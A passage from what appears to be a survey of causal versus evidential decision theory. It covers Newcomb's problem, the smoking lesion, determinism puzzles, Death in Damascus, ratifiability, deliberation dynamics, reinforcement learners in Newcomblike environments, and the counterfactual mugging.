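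Stern finds two gaps in this. First, an agent may already know about an effect of its choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because smoking then explains the low weight, which would otherwise suggest a dangerous genetic condition. Given what she knows, even a free decision to smoke is evidence against the genetic condition, though smoking does nothing to prevent it. Second, the Markov condition is plausible for objective probabilities, but a rational person's credences can connect things that have no causal link.

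Stern argues that a strong assumption about choice would close both gaps. Just before a person makes a genuine choice, she must have the same objective chance of taking each option. If her genes or upbringing made one option more likely, the choice would not be fully hers. Stern doesn't claim to have proved this, and it doesn't fit Susan well, because the lesion is supposed to make her more likely to smoke. In Newcomb's problem, he accepts that an agent who thinks this way should be confident that it is not making a genuine choice. It should then consider only the possibilities in which its choice is genuine. This gives the causal answer, but it requires the agent to ignore the situation it thinks it is almost certainly in.

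### Averages and individuals

Sjölander also objects that both theories, as usually written, use population averages. Evidential decision theory uses the average utility of the people who do *A*, and causal decision theory uses the average utility people would have if everyone did *A*. He proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, in which each agent does whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model of its own counterfactual utility.

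The averages can mislead when people differ. Suppose 60% of a population would be happy only if they smoked, and the other 40% only if they didn't. If happiness counts as 1 and unhappiness as 0, causal agents who know only these figures all smoke, and their average happiness is 0.6. Personal agents who know which group they belong to smoke only if it would make them happy, so their average is 1.

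Sjölander compares the theories by asking which one a policy-maker should impose on everyone, for instance through education. He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other if the agents' models are correct in the respects that their theory uses, and if following a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The result depends mostly on the first condition. A correct model of one's own case gives the exact utility of every option, so it isn't surprising that no other theory does better. Real agents rarely know that much. Sjölander also suspects that some causal theorists meant the individual's utility all along.

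Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows and fill the box accordingly. In his model, personal and causal agents both take two boxes, while evidential agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. The causal theory does better only if imposing it instead of the evidential theory raises the probability of a two-box forecast by less than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the increase must be less than a tenth of a percentage point. Evidential agents therefore do better whenever the predictor responds even slightly to the theory people follow. But this comparison measures the effect of giving people a theory before the forecast, and causal theorists can already grant that being disposed at that point to take one box pays.

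### From the lesion to the two boxes

It is puzzling that so many people take one box in Newcomb's problem if nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke and the two problems have the same structure. Neal tries to lead them from one verdict to the other in small steps. He starts with a lesion that makes people crave cigarettes. An evidential theorist can explain this case by pointing to the craving, so in Neal's second version everyone wants to smoke equally and knows the facts about the lesion. The lesion now affects which decision rule people follow, and those who have it tend to reason causally and therefore smoke.

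Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, thinks this second case is absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also have to promote smoking among people who have never heard of it, and under both rules those people should make the same choice. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everyone has heard of it. Ellery Eells objected that a lesion could not change the decision rule of rational people, because they would all follow the correct one. Neal answers that people can try to be rational and fail, as decades of disagreement over Newcomb's problem show. He adds that if you noticed that people who reason well get cancer more often than people who reason badly, it would be strange to start reasoning badly in order to stay healthy.

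His third case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. If most people in the population would take one box, every opaque box contains the million, and otherwise every one is empty. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto, and each knows that 80% of the city would choose the same way but not which way. Someone who starts out with no idea which, and who thinks of herself as typical, should be 80% confident that the majority agrees with her. The evidential values are:

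- One box: 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 800,000
- Both boxes: 0.2 × 1,001,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 201,000

Yet in Toronto, whatever the majority does, people who take both boxes leave with 1,000 dollars more than those who take one. One-boxers therefore can't use their favourite argument, that people who think like them end up rich. The fourth case is the ordinary Newcomb problem, with a predictor who sorts people into categories by education, medical history and so on, and knows how each category tends to choose. Neal argues that this predictor needs no special powers. The forecast and the choice are correlated because of common causes in people's backgrounds, just as smoking and cancer are correlated because of the lesion.

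The third step is the most persuasive, since it separates an act's being good news from its making anyone richer. But a committed evidential theorist need not change their view, because someone who takes one box in Toronto should still expect to find a million dollars. The second step weakens the appeal to common opinion, since the people who agreed that Susan should smoke may have been picturing a craving. Neal describes his verdicts here as intuitive judgements and allows that an evidential theorist might tell Susan not to smoke.

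He makes an exception to two-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect, because he thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, whose choice would cause the prediction, so causal decision theory would favour one box. Price also gives different answers in different cases, but he does so by revising the concept of causation. He proposes that an agent's causal beliefs should by definition guide the conditional credences it acts on. If the predictor is "supernatural" and the choice and the box's contents are correlated from the agent's own point of view, Price would say that causation is working strangely, and he would take one box. In realistic cases he sides with the causal theorists.

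### When the past and the laws fix the act

In causal decision theory, an agent holds fixed whatever its act can't affect. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that this seems to include the past and the laws of nature. Under determinism, the past and the laws together settle what the agent does, so if it imagines doing anything else, it has to imagine a different past or different laws.

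Ahmed turned this into a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie believes that yesterday's state of the world causes whatever she does today, though she is still free to choose. She must take one of two bets on *P*, the proposition that yesterday's state was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

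Bet 1 leaves Suzie $9 better off than Bet 2 whether *P* is true or false, and she can't change the past, so the causal argument favours Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false and she loses a dollar, whereas if she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins one. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor occasionally makes mistakes, so someone who takes both boxes might leave with $1,001,000. Suzie, however, believes that nobody could ever win the $10 that makes Bet 1 look attractive.

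Adam Elga, himself drawn to the causal view, found a more general conflict. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, begins with two questions. Should someone who is confident that a deterministic theory is true, and who cares only about speaking the truth, say that it is true? And should an agent take two boxes when doing so causally dominates taking one? Causal theorists would like to answer yes to both. In the version that Fusco sets out, the agent answers by raising its hand or keeping it down. Let *D* be the deterministic theory and *H* the claim that the past was such that, given *D*, the agent raises its hand. The agent faces two separate problems:

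- **The bet on the theory:** raising the hand wins a prize if *D* is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if *D* is false.
- **The Newcomb problem:** the agent gets a million dollars if *H* is true, whatever it does, and an extra thousand for keeping its hand down.

If *D* is true, the agent can't keep its hand down when *H* is true and can't raise it when *H* is false.

Suppose the agent holds the past fixed, with credence *h* in *H*. When it imagines keeping its hand down, *D* must be false wherever *H* is true, so its credence that *D* is false is at least *h*. When it imagines raising its hand, *D* can be true only where *H* is, so its credence in *D* is at most *h*. Betting against the theory therefore looks at least as good as betting on it, even if the agent was 99% confident of it. If the agent instead holds the laws fixed, with credence 0.99 in *D*, its credence in *H* is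 at least 0.99 when it imagines raising its hand and at most 0.01 when it imagines keeping it down. So in the Newcomb problem it raises its hand and gives up the thousand dollars, which amounts to taking one box.

A compromise between the two doesn't help. Elga proves that a way of supposing an act can't give both answers that causal theorists want if it rules out the impossible combinations, gives the others some credence, and favours the extra prize, however small.

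One reply is that in a deterministic world, the past depends counterfactually on the present. Schwarz, discussing Ahmed, notes that Cian Dorr has made a strong case for this. On Gibbard and Harper's formula, Suzie then takes Bet 2, as Ahmed thinks she should. Ahmed objects that this dependence isn't causal, so a theory built on it no longer deserves to be called causal decision theory. Such a theory also leads the agent to give up the thousand dollars in Elga's Newcomb problem. Other defenders of causal decision theory blame the usual account of counterfactuals. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) distinguishes the counterfactuals that matter to deliberation from others. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) traces the problem to the standard way of assessing counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different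 if the agent had acted differently.

Joyce replied that if *D* is true, one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, so the agent isn't really facing a decision. He concluded that the agent should consider only cases in which *D* is false. This position is consistent, but in the bet on the theory it leaves only cases in which betting against *D* wins.

Fusco offers a different defence, based on act credences. Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same credences in both problems. Fusco argues that the prizes on offer can change what the agent expects to do, and so change its other credences before it acts. Her example is a woman in Hoboken who can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left 10 dollars in Hoboken if she forecast that the woman would stay, or 15 dollars in Secaucus if she forecast that she would go. If the woman is 75% confident that she will stay,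 the causal values are 7.50 for staying and 3.75 for going. This makes her more confident that she will stay, which raises the value of staying further. In a second problem, another predictor has put 20 dollars in her bank account if he forecast that she would stay, and 5 dollars are waiting in Secaucus if she goes. Going is worth 5 dollars more whatever he forecast, so she becomes more confident that she will go. She therefore ends up with different credences in the two problems, even though she started with the same ones.

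In the same way, Fusco's agent becomes sure that it will raise its hand when it bets on the theory, and sure that it will keep its hand down in the Newcomb problem. If the agent faced both problems at once, adding their payoffs would give a single new problem, where keeping the hand down would dominate only if the extra Newcomb prize were larger than the prize for the bet.

Fusco doesn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and she thinks the practical advice doesn't depend on it. That is true in New Jersey, where the money depends only on the forecasts. In Elga's first problem, the money depends on the laws. The calculation with *h* shows that if the agent holds the past fixed, betting against the theory is at least as good at every value of *h*, so growing confidence that it will raise its hand can't make betting on the theory better. To bet on its own theory, the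 agent also has to let the past vary or give some credence to the impossible combinations. Changes in act credences give a reason to question Elga's assumption of shared credences, but they don't settle whether the past or the laws would have been different.

### Credences after the act

A second challenge is that the agent knows her credences will change. Before she chooses, Susan may be 50% confident that she would get cancer if she smoked, but once she has lit the cigarette, she will be 80% confident. The philosopher Andy Egan argued that an agent should use the later figure because it reflects more information. In his example, Mary is considering shooting a dictator and is fairly sure she would hit him. She knows that a certain lesion makes people inclined to shoot and likely to miss. On her present credences, shooting looks like a good idea, but if she found herself shooting, she would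 expect to miss.

Egan wanted a theory between the causal and the evidential ones, which would take both of Newcomb's boxes and tell Mary not to shoot. It would weight each outcome by Cr(*A* □→ *S* | *A*), the agent's credence in the counterfactual given that it does the act. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that no such middle position exists under assumptions that both sides accept. Gibbard and Harper had already proved the basic result in their original paper, though few people noticed it. It uses the following assumptions:

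- The agent's credences obey the rules of probability, and a conditional credence is the ratio given earlier.
- If *A* is true and "if *A* were done, *S* would be the case" is true, then *S* is true.
- For any *A* and *S*, either *S* would be the case if *A* were done, or *S* would not be. Philosophers call this conditional excluded middle.
- The agent knows what it has done, and updates its credences by conditioning on it.

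The second and third assumptions together imply that, when the agent does *A*, the counterfactual "if *A* were done, *S* would be the case" is true exactly when *S* is true. The proof needs only this consequence:

Cr(*A* □→ *S* | *A*)
= Cr((*A* □→ *S*) and *A*) / Cr(*A*)
= Cr(*S* and *A*) / Cr(*A*)
= Cr(*S* | *A*)

The last line is the credence used in the evidential formula. If Susan uses the causal credences she will have after each act, smoking is worth −79 and not smoking is worth −20, the same as in the evidential calculation.

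Conditional excluded middle seems the most doubtful assumption. If nobody flips a fair coin, there seems to be no fact about whether it would have landed heads. Lewis rejected the principle for this reason and reformulated his theory with counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I flipped the coin, the chance of heads would be one half". Fusco proves that the collapse also occurs in this version of the theory. Her proof requires only that an act which would bring about one set of chances would not also bring about another, which is much harder to deny than conditional excluded middle.

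The lemma does not refute a causal theorist who uses only present credences. Susan can accept that smoking will make her more pessimistic and still deny that this is a reason to abstain, since smoking doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. She can also use the lemma against Egan, because it shows that his rule is evidential decision theory in another form. Fusco finds this reply unsatisfying, since the proof may instead mean that Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't capture the causal view. The causal theorist would also still need to answer Egan's general point that better-informed credences are better guides.

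Fusco prefers to reject the last assumption for counterfactuals about chances. Some statements don't change credences by conditioning. Someone who accepts "it might rain" should have a credence in rain above zero, but conditioning on an ordinary fact can't guarantee this, because she might already have ruled rain out. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chances work similarly. On her account, if an agent is sure that an act would make the chance of cancer 0.5, and then does the act, it should set its credence in cancer to 0.5, even where conditioning on the act would give a different number. For Susan, this would block the move from 0.5 to 0.8. The comparison with "might" gives the exemption some independent support, but Fusco presents it as a sketch, and a critic can fairly ask why Susan should ignore the evidence her own smoking gives her about the lesion.

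## Choices that must agree with the agent's forecast of them

Susan's forecast of whether she would smoke gave her evidence about the lesion, but on the causal view it made no difference to what she should do. In other problems, the forecast determines which act is better. An agent then can't simply work out the best option and take it, because settling on an option changes its forecast, and the new forecast may make a different option best. To describe such problems, a theory has to allow act credences during deliberation, which Spohn and Levi reject.

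### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper adapted the standard example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment was in Aleppo all along. In the decision problem, Death works from a book, written weeks ago from reliable predictions, that names a city for each appointment. The man will die if and only if he is in the city it names for him.

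Suppose the predictions are 90% accurate whichever city the man chooses. Survival is worth 10 to him, death is worth 0, and the trip to Aleppo costs 1. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses the same payoffs:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let *p* be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be there is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The causal values are therefore:

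- Go: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) − 1 = 8 − 8*p*
- Stay: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 1 + 8*p*

They are equal when *p* is 0.4375.

| Credence in going (*p*) | Credence that Death will be in Aleppo | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |

If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, he expects to meet Death there and would do much better to stay. If he is sure he will stay, he would do much better to go. Staying has the higher value when *p* is above 0.4375, going has the higher value when *p* is below it, and the two are equal only at 0.4375.

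Evidential decision theory avoids this difficulty. It assigns going a value of 0, given that the man goes, and staying a value of 1, given that he stays. He expects to die with 90% probability either way, so he may as well stay and save the cost of the trip.

### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey proposed a test that takes the agent's forecast into account. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent once it is sure it will make it. To apply the test, the agent has to separate its decision from the act that follows. It supposes that it has decided on *A*, and compares going through with *A* to doing something else at the last moment. *A* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *B*,

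*V*(*A*, given a decision to do *A*) ≥ *V*(*B*, given a decision to do *A*)

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's decision, so that a last-moment change of act gives no further evidence about what is in the boxes. An agent that has decided to take one box would gain $1,000 by taking both, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because switching to one box would lose the agent $1,000. Requiring ratifiability therefore lets an evidential theorist agree with causal decision theory that the agent should take both boxes.

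Neither of the man's options in Damascus is ratifiable, but some problems have more than one ratifiable choice. For the woman in Hoboken, the money is wherever the predictor expected her to be. If she is sure she will stay, staying is worth 10 dollars and going is worth nothing. If she is sure she will go, going is worth 15 dollars and staying is worth nothing, so both choices are ratifiable even though going pays 5 dollars more. Requiring ratifiability can therefore rule out every option, or allow a worse option along with a better one.

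A randomising device would give the man in Damascus a ratifiable choice. Suppose the device sends him to Aleppo with probability 0.4375, and Death's forecast depends on this probability, not on the outcome of the draw. Both cities are then worth 4.5, so he has no reason to ignore the result. Paul Weirich objected that the story could rule this out by stipulating that if the man randomises, Death will know and will find him wherever he is. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding an option to it. The man still needs to know what to do if he can only choose between the two cities.

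### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms models an agent that keeps revising its forecast of what it will do. At each moment, the agent uses its current credences to calculate the value of each act. It then averages those values, weighting each by how likely it thinks it is to perform that act. This average is the value of the status quo, or what the agent currently expects to get from the whole problem. The agent then becomes more confident that it will perform acts that are better than the status quo. Skyrms says that such a rule "seeks the good".

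Many rules do this. For one that Khan describes, let cov(*A*) be the amount by which the value of *A* exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't, and let Σcov be the total over all acts. At each step, the credence in *A* changes by

(cov(*A*) − Cr(*A*) × Σcov) / (*k* + Σcov)

The constant *k* controls the speed, and a larger *k* makes the agent more cautious. The subtraction in the numerator keeps the credences adding up to 1.

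Suppose the man in Damascus starts with *p* at 0.5, and *k* is 10. Going is worth 4 and staying is worth 5, so the status quo is worth 4.5. Staying exceeds it by 0.5, and going does not exceed it. His credence in going changes by (0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 10.5, or about −0.024.

| Step | Credence in going | Go | Stay | Status quo | New credence in going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.476 |
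| 2 | 0.476 | 4.19 | 4.81 | 4.51 | 0.463 |

Further steps bring him closer to 0.4375. If *k* is 1, however, he overreacts. His credence in going falls to 0.33, rises to 0.68, drops to 0.18, jumps to 0.81, and never settles. Armendt notes that rules with separate steps can make an agent oscillate like this, but that the agent will settle if its adjustments shrink suitably over time. In Death in Damascus, deliberation that seeks the good and changes smoothly always reaches the balance.

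The process rests when no act is better than the status quo. This can happen either because the agent is certain of an act at least as good as the others, as when a causal agent becomes sure that it will take both of Newcomb's boxes, or because every act it might still take has the same value, as in Damascus. Some problems have several resting points, and the agent's starting credences determine which one it reaches. In the Hoboken case, the two acts balance when the woman is 60% confident that she will stay. If she starts more confident than that, she ends up certain of staying and collects the smaller prize.

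### The psychopath button

In 2007, Egan used problems like these to argue that causal decision theory leads to bad choices. In his best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

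Suppose that leaving the button alone is worth 0 to Paul, and pressing it is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is. He puts the chance that he is a psychopath at 95% given that he presses and 1% given that he doesn't. If *r* is his credence that he will press, his overall credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01 + 0.94*r*. The causal value of pressing is therefore 9 − 94*r*.

If Paul thinks there is only a 2% chance that he will press, pressing is worth about 7, and causal decision theory seems to imply that he should press. But if he were sure that he was about to press, pressing would be worth −85. Egan says that he and the people he asked find pressing clearly irrational. He thinks an agent shouldn't choose an option that it confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Evidential decision theory also implies that Paul shouldn't press, because it values pressing at −85 and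 refraining at 0.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan has misapplied the theory. Egan has Paul make a binding choice before considering all his evidence about what his act would cause, and Paul's growing inclination to press is part of that evidence. As Paul leans towards pressing, he becomes more confident that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. Joyce holds that Paul must take this into account before he acts. Paul reaches a balance when his credence that he will press is about 0.096 and his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, when both options are worth 0.

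Frank Arntzenius had already made a similar proposal, in which Paul should end his deliberation in a mixed state, giving some credence to each act. Joyce agrees about how deliberation should go but disagrees about regret. Arntzenius wants to avoid decisions that the agent can foresee regretting, and he thinks a mixed decision does this. Joyce holds that Paul may rationally choose an act he knows he will regret, provided that its expected value is highest given all his present evidence. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the mixed proposal miscalculates expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

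Armendt's reply requires less of the agent. He applies it to Egan's example of Mary, who may have a lesion that spoils her aim. Causal decision theory endorses shooting while she expects to hit, and holding back once her inclination to shoot makes her expect a miss. Armendt thinks Egan applies the earlier endorsement to Mary's later beliefs. The reply explains why shooting seems irrational to anyone who has thought briefly about Mary's situation. But Armendt also allows agents to stop deliberating early if they have to, so the theory could still endorse shooting for an agent who must act on her first impressions.

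Other defenders question whether the button raises a new difficulty. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2020) argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are its intentions. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends the theory, but acknowledges that the act the theory supposedly recommends seems absurd and would almost certainly kill the agent.

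### Acting from an even balance

The replies of Joyce and Arntzenius leave Paul with two equally good options, but he still has to press the button or leave it alone. Schwarz describes one response: decision theory should primarily recommend a state of decision or indecision rather than an act. On this view, Paul has done what rationality requires once he reaches the balance, but this doesn't explain what he should do next. His credence of 0.096 is a forecast, not an instruction to press about one time in ten, and he can't carry out a mixture of the two acts without a randomising device.

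Joyce's theory permits either act at the balance, since both have the same expected value. But Egan's informants thought that Paul should leave the button alone. If Paul refrains and remains confident that he isn't a psychopath, he will think he has missed out on about 9 units of utility, whereas if he presses, he will think he has lost 85. Causal decision theory gives no weight to this difference beyond what is already in the expected values.

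Paul also can't break the tie with a rule that he knows he will follow. If he knows that he always chooses the safer act when two options tie, he can predict that he will refrain. That makes him more confident that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing becomes better and the tie disappears. Whatever breaks the tie must be something he can't foresee or leaves out of his deliberation. Armendt says that the agent simply "picks" between tied options, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins. Unlike the tins, though, Paul's options stop being equally good once he starts to pick one.

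### The tickle defence

The instability arises because the agent treats its own act as evidence. Eells argued that an ideally self-aware agent would no longer do so by the end of deliberation. His argument would also allow evidential decision theory to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The argument takes its name from a thought experiment. Suppose an agent feels a tickle in its little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once the agent has noticed whether the tickle is there, its choice tells it nothing more about the money. Susan's craving for cigarettes could play the same role, although it is a less reliable sign. Imagine 1,600 women, half of whom have the lesion:

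| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a craving | 630 of 720 | 70 of 80 |
| Women without a craving | 10 of 80 | 90 of 720 |
| All women | 640 of 800 | 160 of 800 |

Overall, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, as in Susan's original problem. But among women with a craving, 87.5% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. If Susan feels a craving, she should be 87.5% confident that she has the lesion before she decides, and smoking won't change that. The evidential value of smoking is then −86.5 and that of abstaining is −87.5, so she should smoke according to both theories.

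Agents don't always feel a craving or a tickle, so Eells looked for something that every reflective agent could know. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational agent choose an act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. An agent that fully knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has whatever evidence its act could provide about the cause. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a metatickle. If *T* is the description of the agent's beliefs and desires and *C* is the common cause, then

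Cr(*C* | *A* and *T*) = Cr(*C* | *T*)

The assumption rules out a cause that affects the agent's decision rule without affecting its beliefs or desires. Neal's second lesion, which makes people reason causally, is such a cause, so an agent could know exactly how much it wants a cigarette and still learn something about the lesion from how it decides. Lewis objected more broadly that decision theory should also advise agents who don't know how strong their desires are, or whose choices depend on other things too, though he accepted that a fully self-aware agent can't face a Newcomb problem. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory also demands abilities that real agents may lack, such as weighing every relevant causal hypothesis, and that a fair comparison should use the best version of each theory.

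### Whether deliberation removes the evidence

Even an ideal agent has to acquire its self-knowledge somehow. Skyrms tried to model this for an evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem, and found that the agent might get stuck. Let the gap be the agent's credence in the million given that it takes one box, minus its credence in the million given that it takes both. The evidential value of one box exceeds the value of both by

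1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

Taking one box is better as long as the gap is larger than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as it becomes certain of either act. An agent that begins undecided therefore leans towards one box. As it becomes more certain of that choice, the gap shrinks to 0.001, where the two options have equal value and deliberation stops. By then the agent is almost sure that it will take one box. It becomes certain of taking both only if it was already close to certain of doing so at the start.

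Huttegger thinks this agent stops too soon. Its options are tied, but its act still gives it some evidence about the box, so it could learn more by reflecting further on its beliefs and desires. In his model, the gap shrinks as the agent deliberates, however likely it thinks each act is. Suppose the gap starts at 0.98 and halves with every round of reflection. For nine rounds, taking one box remains better, and the agent becomes more confident that it will do so. After the tenth, the gap is about 0.00096 and taking both boxes becomes better, so the agent's confidence starts to shift toward taking both. As the gap approaches zero, the advantage of taking both approaches 1,000 dollars, and the agent eventually becomes certain that it will.

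Huttegger proves that this happens for a wide range of rules, provided that reflection removes the evidence. With the usual prizes, reflection has to remove nearly all of the evidence. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, the gap falls below 0.001 only when the agent thinks that, given everything it knows about itself, the predictor is right less than 50.05% of the time. This is a lot to expect of an agent that started out thinking the predictor was 99% accurate.

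Huttegger accepts that reflection will sometimes fail. An agent may believe that the predictor knows something about how the agent chooses that the agent can't discover by introspection, and this belief isn't obviously irrational. He says that such an agent doesn't see itself as acting "with integrity", which would require its choice to rest purely on its credences, utilities and a decision rule it endorses. He regards this as a failure of agency that should also trouble causal theorists, since a causal agent in the same position may take both boxes while doubting that its reasons explain its choice. But the predictor in Newcomb's story is more impressive if it knows something the agent doesn't, so Huttegger's model may exclude the cases that people find hardest.

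Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, where the details of reflection matter more. An evidential agent is indifferent between the cities when its credence that Death is in Aleppo given that it stays, plus its credence that Death is in Aleppo given that it goes, equals 0.9. More generally, if survival is worth *a*, death *b* and the trip costs *c*, the total at which it is indifferent is

1 − *c* / (*a* − *b*)

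The agent prefers to stay if the two credences add up to more than this total, and to go if they add up to less. With a 90% accurate predictor, the credences are 0.1 and 0.9, so their total is 1 and the agent prefers to stay. Khan considers a natural form of reflection in which the two credences move towards each other at the same speed. Their total stays at 1 until they meet at 0.5, so the agent ends up certain that it will stay. A causal agent that deliberates in Skyrms's way ends up indifferent between the two options, with a credence of 0.4375 in going. To match it, the evidential agent would have to follow a different path and reach independence at exactly that credence. Khan concludes that Huttegger's method doesn't yet reconcile the two theories in unstable problems.

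The agent's final beliefs are also strange. It began by thinking that Death's book was 90% accurate and is now certain that it will stay in Damascus, yet it thinks Death is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus. Huttegger notices a similar oddity in the simplest version of his Newcomb model, where an agent certain of taking both boxes still thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. He removes the oddity by also assuming that such an agent becomes sure the box is empty. The model permits this assumption but doesn't require it, so removing evidence by reflection doesn't by itself keep an agent's beliefs about the predictor consistent with its forecast of its own act.

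### Learners that settle only on ratifiable policies

A program that never reasons about its own beliefs can also come to make ratifiable choices. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many such programs estimate the reward from each action in each situation, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. The standard theory assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the action.

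*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies Newcomblike decision processes, in which the rewards and the next situation can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. The policy may give a probability for each action. The paper's example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which to expect, careful driving may look better. But if drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may start cutting in front of them. Comparing individual days doesn't reveal this drawback, because it comes from the policy and not from what the car does on a particular day.

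Their main theorem states that if a learner meets two conditions and its policy settles, it must settle on one that is ratifiable in every situation the learner visits infinitely often. A policy is ratifiable in a situation if each action it might take there has the highest value of any available action, given that the learner follows that policy. The first condition is that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes actions whose estimated value is highest or very close to it. The second is that, if its policy settles, its estimates approach the true values of the actions under that policy. Several standard methods meet the second condition if the learner tries every action infinitely often, suitably reduces the size of its updates, and faces rewards that change smoothly with its policy.

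The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner settled on a policy that sometimes takes action *a*, although another action *b* would bring more reward under the same policy. Its estimates would eventually show that *b* is better. It would then take *a* less and less often, so it would not have settled on that policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability that matches the learner's probability of taking one box. Call this *x*. The full box is worth 10 and the clear box is worth 5, so the average rewards are:

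- One box: 10*x*
- Both boxes: 10*x* + 5

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. A learner that meets the conditions can therefore only settle on taking both boxes, and it earns 5 each time. But a policy's average reward is 5 + 5*x*, so always taking one box would earn 10. The learner never discovers this because it compares actions only under its current policy, much as a causal theorist compares the two values in a single row of the Newcomb table.

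This result depends on how the predictor works. Bell and colleagues point out that the problem becomes an ordinary one if the predictor instead forecasts each individual action with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Rewards then depend only on the action, and a learner that tries both actions finds that taking one box pays more. The result also depends on how much the learner explores. A learner that stops taking both boxes may keep taking only one because it has no accurate estimate of what taking both would pay.

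The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, surviving earns a reward of 10, travelling carries no penalty, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the learner does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns an average of 5. A common type of learner takes the action that currently looks best, except when it occasionally explores, so it can never give the two cities equal probability. If it explores the other city 1% of the time, it earns only about 0.2 on average, because Death is nearly always in the city the learner favours.

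Learners that vary their probabilities gradually do better. Bell and colleagues simulated some in a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so that the best policy goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably reached this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which such a learner almost surely never settles, because learning drives it away from the only ratifiable policy.

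Other researchers have studied learners that assign values directly to policies. Bell and colleagues report that these learners usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In the Newcomb problem above, a learner that compared always taking both boxes with always taking one would find average rewards of 5 and 10, respectively, and learn to take one.

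## Asking what would follow from a different policy

In Newcomb's problem, a learner that compares whole policies learns to take one box, while a learner that compares acts under its current policy learns to take both. An agent that reasons its way to a choice can also make either comparison. It can ask what would follow if it acted differently this once, or if it were disposed to act differently whenever it was in this position. The answers can differ even when the agent can already see everything its payoff depends on.

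### The counterfactual mugging

A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin in front of an agent. On tails, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, she gives it 10,000 dollars, but only if she predicted that it would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has just landed tails. If the predictor never errs, the policies of paying and refusing compare as follows.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
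|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paying policy is worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950 dollars before the toss. If the predictor is imperfect but equally accurate about both policies, paying is still better as long as she is right with probability greater than 0.505.

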